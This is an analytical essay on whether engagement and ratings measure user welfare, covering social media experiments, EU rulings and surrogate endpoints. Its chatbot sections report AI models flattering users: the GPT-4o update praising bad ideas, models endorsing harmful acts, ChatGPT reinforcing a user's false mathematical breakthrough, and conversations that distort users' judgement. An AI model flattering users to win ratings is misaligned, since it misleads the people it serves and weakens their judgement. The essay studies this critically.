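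In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Meta. The changes it sought included turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and adopting a "less engagement-oriented" recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Some lawyers are sceptical, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis as contestable.

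The Commission's finding of 6 November against TikTok's "For You" feed deals most directly with the choice of proxy. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described it as the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The Commission objects that watching or liking videos about sadness or body image brings more of them. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to what users say they want. TikTok says the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it already gives users direct control.

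If the Commission confirms this finding, TikTok would have to remove viewing time from its ranking formula. The company could still use viewing time in launch tests or as a company goal, so the feed could still come to favour videos that keep people watching. Relying on explicit preferences is also difficult because few users state them. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few per cent of users touch any control over what they see other than following accounts. One platform raised that share as much as tenfold by making the controls easier to find.

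All three findings are preliminary. The Commission has also proposed new legislation, including the Digital Fairness Act, which it published on 11 November. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that this act and the KIDS Act are the first EU proposals to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to the Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it.

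Meta's data suggest that such an option would do little unless it were the default. 0.72% of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, while 35% left them hidden when the app hid them automatically.

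## Whether heavy use shows that people benefit

Platforms argue that people keep returning only to what they value. This argument rests on *revealed preference*, the idea that people's choices show what they want. Unlike a researcher, a user knows whether Instagram keeps her close to her cousins or merely fills a bus ride. Her use of an app is also stronger evidence than her complaints about it in a survey, because using it for an hour a day means giving up that time, and complaining requires no sacrifice. If she keeps coming back, anyone who says she would be better off without the app needs a good reason to overrule her.

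People also put a high price on access. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks. The students knew they might later get a random offer, which would apply only if it met their price. Asking for too much could therefore lose them an offer they would have liked, and asking for too little could commit them to a bad deal. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47, and about nine in ten wanted at least some payment.

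### Two selves sharing a feed

People don't always want what they consume, however. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl without thinking, and a kind host refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling might have been right if the bowl had held salad, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases.

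One model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the reflective self can decide to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and the model measures welfare by what this self wants.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. After each post there is a chance *q* that she wants more, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. Each post is worth *v* to her on average, minus *W*, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. In the second phase she has had enough, but each post has a chance *p* of drawing her on to another. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". This phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each one costs her *W* and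 gives her nothing. Adding the phases together gives

posts per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In this invented example, *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. The platform tries two changes to its feed.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Posts per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
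| More interesting | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

Both changes make the average visit 40% longer, so they would score the same in an A/B test of time spent, even though one takes away most of what the user got from the app and the other adds to it. If the platform keeps making the feed more tempting, visits grow to 15 posts, at which point they are worth nothing to her. If they grow any longer, she stops opening the app. The platform would see engagement rise steadily until she suddenly quit, like the heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

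Tempting posts may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in *p*. The value of a visit then peaks at 6, when *p* is 0.5 and she sees 11 posts. The longest visits, of nearly 19 posts, are again worth nothing to her. Some increases in engagement are therefore good for users, but the platform can't tell from the length of visits when to stop making posts more tempting.

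The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so greed does not explain the problem. The model measures welfare by what users prefer on reflection, which is disputable. A person may look back on an evening of silly videos as wasted because she thinks she ought to have been reading, even though she enjoyed it. The model favors revealed preference in one respect, by assuming that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth and so never open an app that leaves them worse off on average.

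### Use that people would rather not have

Experiments on self-control suggest that heavy use does not always show that people benefit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, summarise an experiment in which they offered people incentives to use their phones less and let them set limits on their own future screen time. Someone who always used her phone as much as she wanted would have no reason to set a limit, since it could only stop her from doing something she might choose later. Yet letting people set limits substantially reduced their use.

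People also paid too little attention to how using an app today makes them want it tomorrow, and were partly unaware of their self-control problems. In a model that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted to these results, a lack of self-control accounts for 31% of social media use. Participants seemed to benefit from cutting down. They were less likely to report losing sleep, or using their phones to procrastinate or take their minds off anxiety, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an account from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR).

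The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions about temptation and habit, because nobody can observe which minutes a person would have chosen with perfect self-control. If it is roughly right, users would rather have spent about 19 minutes of every hour of use on something else, and would still choose the other 41. This is a serious problem for a company that counts every minute as a benefit, but it doesn't show that most use is a mistake.

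### What happens when people leave

Researchers can also pay people to leave a platform and see how they feel. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) did this before the 2020 American presidential election in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week, so that everyone experienced deactivating an account. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

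Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Averaged over the two platforms and the three questions, the change was roughly equivalent to four people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

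The researchers found no significant difference between people whose use was above the median and those below it. If time spent measured benefit, the heavier users should have had more to lose.

Among participants who let the researchers track their apps, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but about three-quarters of that time went to other apps. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore compares Facebook and Instagram with alternatives such as TikTok and YouTube, and provides little evidence about life without social media.

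The sample is also a problem. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and only those willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week could take part. This excluded people who valued Facebook more than that, for whom the revealed-preference argument is most plausible. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, though the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

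Two of the lead researchers had published a smaller Facebook experiment in 2020, which randomised 2,897 of the 1.9 million people who saw its advertisements. Its participants also wanted substantial payments to leave Facebook, and those who left felt better. Allcott and colleagues write that the benefit was larger for people who had felt worse to begin with, but this pattern did not appear in the 2020 election experiment. The earlier participants also reported spending more of their freed time offline, but this was their own estimate, while the later experiment recorded which apps people opened.

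A defender of revealed preference can reply that people care about more than their mood. Someone may check Facebook before an election because she wants to know what is going on, and accept that doing so will make her somewhat anxious. This reply works if welfare consists in getting what one wants, but not if it consists in feeling good.

### Using an app that you wish nobody used

The student experiment addresses this reply directly because it measured what people wanted, not how they felt. On average, students wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while everyone else stayed. Bursztyn and colleagues then told them that the other participating students at their university would also be offered money to deactivate. The average price fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram, as you would expect for products that are more useful when friends are on them.

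Finally, the researchers asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students, including the person answering. The average TikTok user no longer wanted money and would have paid $24 to make this happen. The average Instagram user would have paid $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something.

The same person can want $55 to quit TikTok alone and also be willing to pay $24 for everyone on campus to quit. The average user is $24 worse off than she would be on a campus without TikTok, but if she quit alone she would lose another $55, leaving her $79 worse off. Staying is therefore rational and doesn't imply a lack of self-control, but it doesn't show that TikTok is good for her.

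The researchers' later brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), adds that 83% of the participants who didn't use TikTok would also have paid something to remove it from campus. Among users who wanted a platform gone, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. A company could exploit this by making non-users feel more excluded, which would increase use while leaving both users and non-users worse off.

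The students may have been expressing something else, such as a dislike of big technology companies or of watching their friends stare at phones. To test this, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. Students wanted those apps to exist, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. So the method doesn't automatically produce negative values, but students may disapprove of TikTok more than of maps.

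The answers about TikTok are also somewhat inconsistent. Although 60% of its users would have paid for a four-week campus-wide break, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have preferred a temporary break to a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 57% said they would prefer a world without the platform, more than the 46% who would have paid for a break.

The participants were all students, disproportionately women, and only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and Instagram participants put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so doubts about whether the deactivation would happen probably don't explain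 the result.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

The experiments so far concern whole apps, but a platform has to choose individual posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether users wanted the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Users then went through the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

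The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 SD. They made readers angrier (0.27 SD), but also slightly happier (0.12 SD). Users liked the ranked tweets a little more overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 SD. For politics, the ranking gave users less of what they said they wanted than showing the latest tweets did, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking kept people on the site longer.

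Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user had most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. People may sincerely want such a feed, but it could leave them with a worse understanding of their opponents, who have no say in the ranking.

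This may partly be because the pool held only about twenty tweets per person. Twitter had picked half of them for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to promote. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed became much less hostile and didn't show users more from their own side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also had to stop and judge every tweet, which people don't do when they scroll through a feed.

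### Testing other rankings on real users

Asking people about their feed in more depth might produce better results. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted to see and built feeds from the answers. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the baseline and the rest had no preference. A structured manual method did about as well as the baseline, with 33% preferring the feed it produced and 28% preferring the baseline. People liked the interview-based feeds more, but that isn't evidence that they benefited from using them.

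*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent independent experiments, which lasted six months. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) around the 2024 American election. The experiment compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. Two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. A third showed posts that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A fourth favoured political posts likely to interest both parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

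On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media (0.038 SD), and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

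Judged only by time spent, these rankings would therefore have failed on Facebook and succeeded on X. The outcomes that people care about did not always improve together either. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 SD, one of the two largest reductions, but made reported experiences worse by 0.068 SD. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read, and that the added posts may have displaced ones that users valued.

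The extension worked only on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing every feed could have larger effects. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Other experiments on X have had mixed results. Stray and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues demoted polarising posts for ten days and narrowed the gap in warmth by 2.1 points. In another experiment, published in 2026, Gauthier and colleagues switched people between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in hostility between parties.

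### What use can still show

Almost all of these effects are small, as defenders of social media reasonably point out. Leaving Facebook helped about a fifth as much as the average psychological treatment in a review that Allcott and colleagues cite. Such results are hard to reconcile with the claim that these platforms are ruining the lives of most adults who use them.

But the small effects are also hard to reconcile with the claim that time spent measures benefit. Facebook users in the control group whose phones the researchers tracked spent about 51 minutes a day on the app. If that time had done users much good, losing most of it for weeks should have left them worse off. Perhaps other apps supplied the same benefits, in which case social media as a whole may do more good than the experiment suggests. But a company asking whether an extra ten minutes on its own product benefits users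 should compare that time with whatever they would otherwise have been doing.

Some users may also have gained more than the average from leaving. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. Like the platforms' own feed tests, an experiment that removes one person at a time misses harm that comes from everyone else being on the platform.

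Use is still some evidence of benefit. Someone who keeps using a product probably prefers that to being the only one of her friends without it, which is a good reason not to take it away from her alone. Choosing to open an app is better evidence than staying on it after the next video starts automatically, although people may also open it out of habit. Time spent is more reliable evidence when people stop once they have what they came for and nobody feels left out for not using the product, as with maps. The same is probably true of a chatbot that fixes spreadsheet formulas, but perhaps not of one that people talk to every night, since they can come to want it more without liking it more.

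An increase in use after a product change is the weakest evidence that people benefit, because either a better product or a more tempting one can cause it. A developer could learn more by letting some users set their own limits on use before the change goes live. If their limits remove most of the increase, the product has probably become harder to stop using without becoming more useful.

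## Using people's ratings to train chatbots

Chatbot developers track how often people come back, as social platforms do, but in training they have relied more on people's ratings of individual answers. An advantage of ratings over usage data is that someone who keeps chatting out of habit can still press thumbs-down. How well a rating reflects welfare depends on who gives it, what they know and how soon they have to decide.

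### From a rating to a reward

Developers collect ratings from paid raters and from users. Paid raters usually compare two answers to a stranger's question, following written instructions. They can take time to check facts, and the developer can tell them to mark down flattery, but they know only what the stranger typed and won't be affected by the results. Users know their own lives much better, but they rate answers only when they feel like it and for any reason. A user who asks who was to blame for a quarrel she was in is also rating a judgment of her own conduct.

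Paying raters doesn't necessarily prevent flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 study by Anthropic in which reward models trained on human preferences often scored "convincingly-written sycophantic responses" above more accurate ones that contradicted the user.

It can also be unclear what a rating refers to. ChatGPT users rate single responses, whereas Sharma and colleagues treat a thumbs-up on Claude as a rating of the whole conversation. If a user gives a thumbs-up after forty answers, the developer has to credit all of them or guess which ones she liked. Users also usually give their rating before the consequences appear, as in the sisters' quarrel.

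The developer then combines the predicted rating with other rewards. Suppose a user describes the quarrel with her sister and the chatbot generates two answers. The candid one explains why her sister may be upset, and the flattering one says she did nothing wrong. The developer's main reward scores quality against written standards, and a second model predicts the chance of a thumbs-up. If *w* is the share of the total weight that goes to the thumbs-up prediction,

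reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × P(thumbs-up).

| Answer | Quality | P(thumbs-up) | Reward if *w* = 0 | Reward if *w* = 0.2 | Reward if *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Common training methods compare each answer's score with the average for the same prompt and make the above-average answers more likely. With *w* at 0 or 0.2, training reinforces the candid answer. Once *w* passes one third, training reinforces the flattering answer, even though the quality scores haven't changed and the candid answer's is still higher.

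The value of *w* at which the flattering answer wins depends on how far apart the two answers' quality scores are. If the scores were 0.8 and 0.75, the flattering answer would win once *w* passed about 0.11. Scores are probably closer together for personal advice than for code, because no quick test shows which advice is right. With a spreadsheet formula, the version that works is likely to get both the higher quality score and more thumbs-ups, in which case it wins whatever the weight. The same weights can therefore do damage on some kinds of question but not others.

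### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI believes that something like this happened to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The April update combined changes to how the company used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so we don't know how much of the problem that reward caused.

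The update generally scored well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in the test were also more likely to return each day. Flattery could have raised both users' approval and their return rate, so the two results may not be independent evidence that the update was good.

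Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test that could have settled the matter, so the company had to choose between good metrics and the testers' impressions, and it relied on the metrics.

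OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday the company changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

It is unclear why the public hated a model that the test users had liked. The most vocal users may not have been typical, or people may enjoy one flattering answer but tire of the flattery after a week. The second explanation fits OpenAI's first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

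OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. These changes are sensible, but one correct warning doesn't show how often testers' impressions are right. A company that relies on those impressions should record which updates felt wrong to testers and what happened after each launch. OpenAI also planned to weigh "long-term user satisfaction" heavily when it uses feedback. That would help with the timing of ratings, but not with harms that users never notice.

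The rollback did not fix the problem either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version OpenAI had just restored. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. By then 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) reports that they were protesting, partly because they found its successor cold, but how much they liked GPT-4o does not show whether it was good for them.

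### What flattery did to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues published the final results of their flattery research in *Science* in March 2026, adding a third experiment to those in the 2025 preprint.

The researchers first compared 11 models with people. Human replies to 3,027 requests for advice endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher. Across 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The Decoder describes a milder case, in which someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit said that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

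These percentages leave out answers that took no explicit side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice took a side and were counted. When the models gave a verdict, they approved far more often than people did, but it is not true that they approved of nearly everything users told them.

The experiments involved 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, the live chat described earlier, participants discussed a conflict of their own. The table compares people who received flattering replies with those who received critical ones.

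| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, perhaps because people already have firm views about their own quarrels. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. These messages are closer to behaviour than participants' ratings of their own willingness, though nobody sent them.

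Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments they were also 13% more willing to return to the same model for similar questions. A developer who trained on these ratings, or launched whichever version brought more people back, would have favoured the flattering version, which made people less willing to apologise.

Warm and machine-like replies had similar effects on people's judgements, which suggests that the verdict matters more than the warmth. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written, but it influenced their view of the dispute about as much.

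Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Developers face the same problem, since a chatbot that avoids giving a verdict may still leave a user thinking it agrees with her.

### How users rated conversations that could weaken their judgement

Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in ratings from Claude's users. They had a language model flag conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*. Claude could distort a user's beliefs, for example, by confirming without question her suspicion that her partner is manipulating her. Anthropic's summary reports that in a week of conversations from December 2025, severe cases ranged from about 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs to 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases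 of each kind occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user had actually acted against her values, for instance if she regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, but it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief.

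This suggests that people can give useful ratings once they have seen the consequences, provided they recognise them as bad. But the signs that users had acted often included expressions of regret, which weakens this evidence because people who say they regret something are likely to rate it badly. The higher ratings for risky conversations are also only a correlation, since users chose whether to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

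Sharma and colleagues also checked whether optimising for the reward model described earlier would make disempowering answers more common. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, they generated 32 answers and had the reward model pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among those picked changed little as the sets grew. The thumbs data alone would lead you to expect a rise, so training a reward model for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness may remove some of the bias. But this reward model did not penalise disempowering answers, so a developer who wants fewer of them would need one that does.

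### Where ratings work well

Anderson and colleagues think ratings work well when people can judge success immediately. Consistent with this, Anthropic found almost no disempowerment potential in conversations about software, but a rate of about 9.5% in those about relationships and lifestyle. Software was the most common subject, at about 40% of conversations. The user is also often the only person who knows what she needed, and ratings cover unusual requests that no test designer would have thought of.

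As with role standards, the alternative to using people's ratings may leave a company's own staff to decide what a good answer is. Even in the GPT-4o case, feedback from the public helped OpenAI spot the mistake within two days.

These are good reasons to keep collecting ratings, but not to give them the same weight for every kind of request. A developer could weight them heavily for code and lightly for advice about relationships. Sorting requests by subject would not always work, since someone who asks for help wording an email may really be asking whether to end a friendship.

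### What OpenAI says it optimises for

*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which OpenAI published after the GPT-4o update, says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It adds that less time in the product is often a sign of success. Whether users did what they came for is a better target than a thumbs-up for most practical tasks, although OpenAI does not explain how it measures this. The target is less suitable for the quarrelling sisters, because a user who came to hear that she was right can leave having heard it. OpenAI partly addresses such cases by saying that ChatGPT should help people think through personal decisions instead of deciding for them.

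The same statement says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because people returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that return rates had already become an important measure inside the company by April 2025. They also report that in October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, a figure that Platformer also reported.

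As on social platforms, a goal for daily users can influence which versions a company launches, even though it is not a training reward. OpenAI could meet such a goal by making ChatGPT more useful, but flattery may also help to meet it. To find out whether flattery was helping, OpenAI would have to track sycophancy alongside return rates. It would also have to be willing to reject a version that raised both.

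### The lawsuits against OpenAI

American states are now asking courts to decide whether OpenAI encouraged flattery for profit. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy into ChatGPT to prolong conversations, gather training data and sell subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks. Over several weeks, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, and he bought a subscription after it told him he would need one to develop his theory. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret, because "yes" is often the correct answer.

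Later in June, OpenAI said it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of states, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York and California lead the coalition, which is examining user engagement among other subjects.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI separately: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also allege the chatbot has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others.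 The states want damages, civil penalties and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT.

The public evidence supports part of this. OpenAI measured return rates and launched a flattering version that had done well on them. But a company can select for flattery without intending to, and OpenAI says the April update was a mistake. It reversed the update within days. The states' other main claim, that OpenAI misled consumers about safety, depends less on why ChatGPT flattered people than on what the company knew and what it told consumers.

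OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", while accepting that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that, according to the company, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures suggest that most teenagers' use is ordinary, but a teenager who does homework with ChatGPT may also confide in it, and the average could be this low even if a few users talked to it for hours every night.

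## Testing a proxy against the outcome before training on it

OpenAI began to suspect its thumbs-up reward only after it had trained and released a model using it. A developer can look for this kind of problem earlier by running an experiment that measures both the proxy and the outcome. Medical researchers have the most developed methods for this, because they often have to judge a treatment by a quick measure, which they call a *surrogate*. For example, they may measure tumour size when they care about how long patients live.

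### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, in which a chamber of the heart contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors wanted to treat these beats because they make the heart pump too little blood and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill within minutes. Patients with extra beats were also more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

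The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested in the late 1980s whether suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent deaths. The researchers tried three drugs on 2,309 patients, and at least one drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) says that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a second trial, of the third drug, also ended early because more patients were dying on it.

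The drugs had already suppressed the extra beats in every patient in the comparison, so a failure to suppress them can't explain the deaths. Extra beats predicted death, but perhaps mainly because they were a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing the beats did not repair the heart, and the drugs did harm in some other way.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to be trustworthy. *Informed decision-making* quotes his definition, which is roughly that a valid test for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome. His main condition is that once you know someone's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they had tells you nothing more about their outcome. If *Y* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *W* the treatment,

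P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, so P(*Y* | *S*) must differ from P(*Y*). For a chatbot, the main condition means that users who gave the same rating should be equally well off three months later, whether they used the flattering version or the candid one. If those who used the flattering version are worse off, the ratings don't capture the full effect of the version on users' welfare.

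The surrogate has to capture every way in which the treatment affects the outcome, including harms that nobody has thought of. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". To check it, researchers need a trial that measured the outcome, which is what they hoped to avoid by using a surrogate. They also have to show that the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome once the surrogate is accounted for, and a small trial can easily miss such a difference. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* warns that a marker can meet the criteria for one intervention and fail them for others. For example, ratings might meet them for a change that makes a chatbot faster but not for one that makes it warmer.

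The surrogate and the outcome may also have common causes, which *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* says the criterion doesn't take into account. Cheerful people, for example, may give higher ratings and do better in life. If the flattering version raises everyone's ratings, a user who gives it four stars is probably less cheerful than one who gives the candid version four stars. The four-star users in the two groups can therefore differ even though random assignment makes the groups alike as a whole.

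### Why a strong correlation is not enough

A developer might hope to avoid all this by checking that users who give higher ratings are better off. In this invented example, *ease* is how easily a chatbot can solve a user's problem and *flattery* is how much it flatters her:

rating = ease + flattery

welfare = ease − 0.5 × flattery.

Suppose ease and flattery are unrelated across users of one model, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Ratings and welfare then have a correlation of 0.76, and each extra rating point goes with 0.7 extra points of welfare on average. Most of the variation comes from ease, which raises both ratings and welfare.

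Suppose the developer then releases a model that raises everyone's rating by 1. Based on the earlier relationship between ratings and welfare, welfare should rise by 0.7. It rises by 1 if the new model solves problems more easily, but falls by 0.5 if the model instead adds one unit of flattery. Checking the correlation again after the release would not reveal the mistake, because it stays at 0.76 when everyone's scores move by the same amount.

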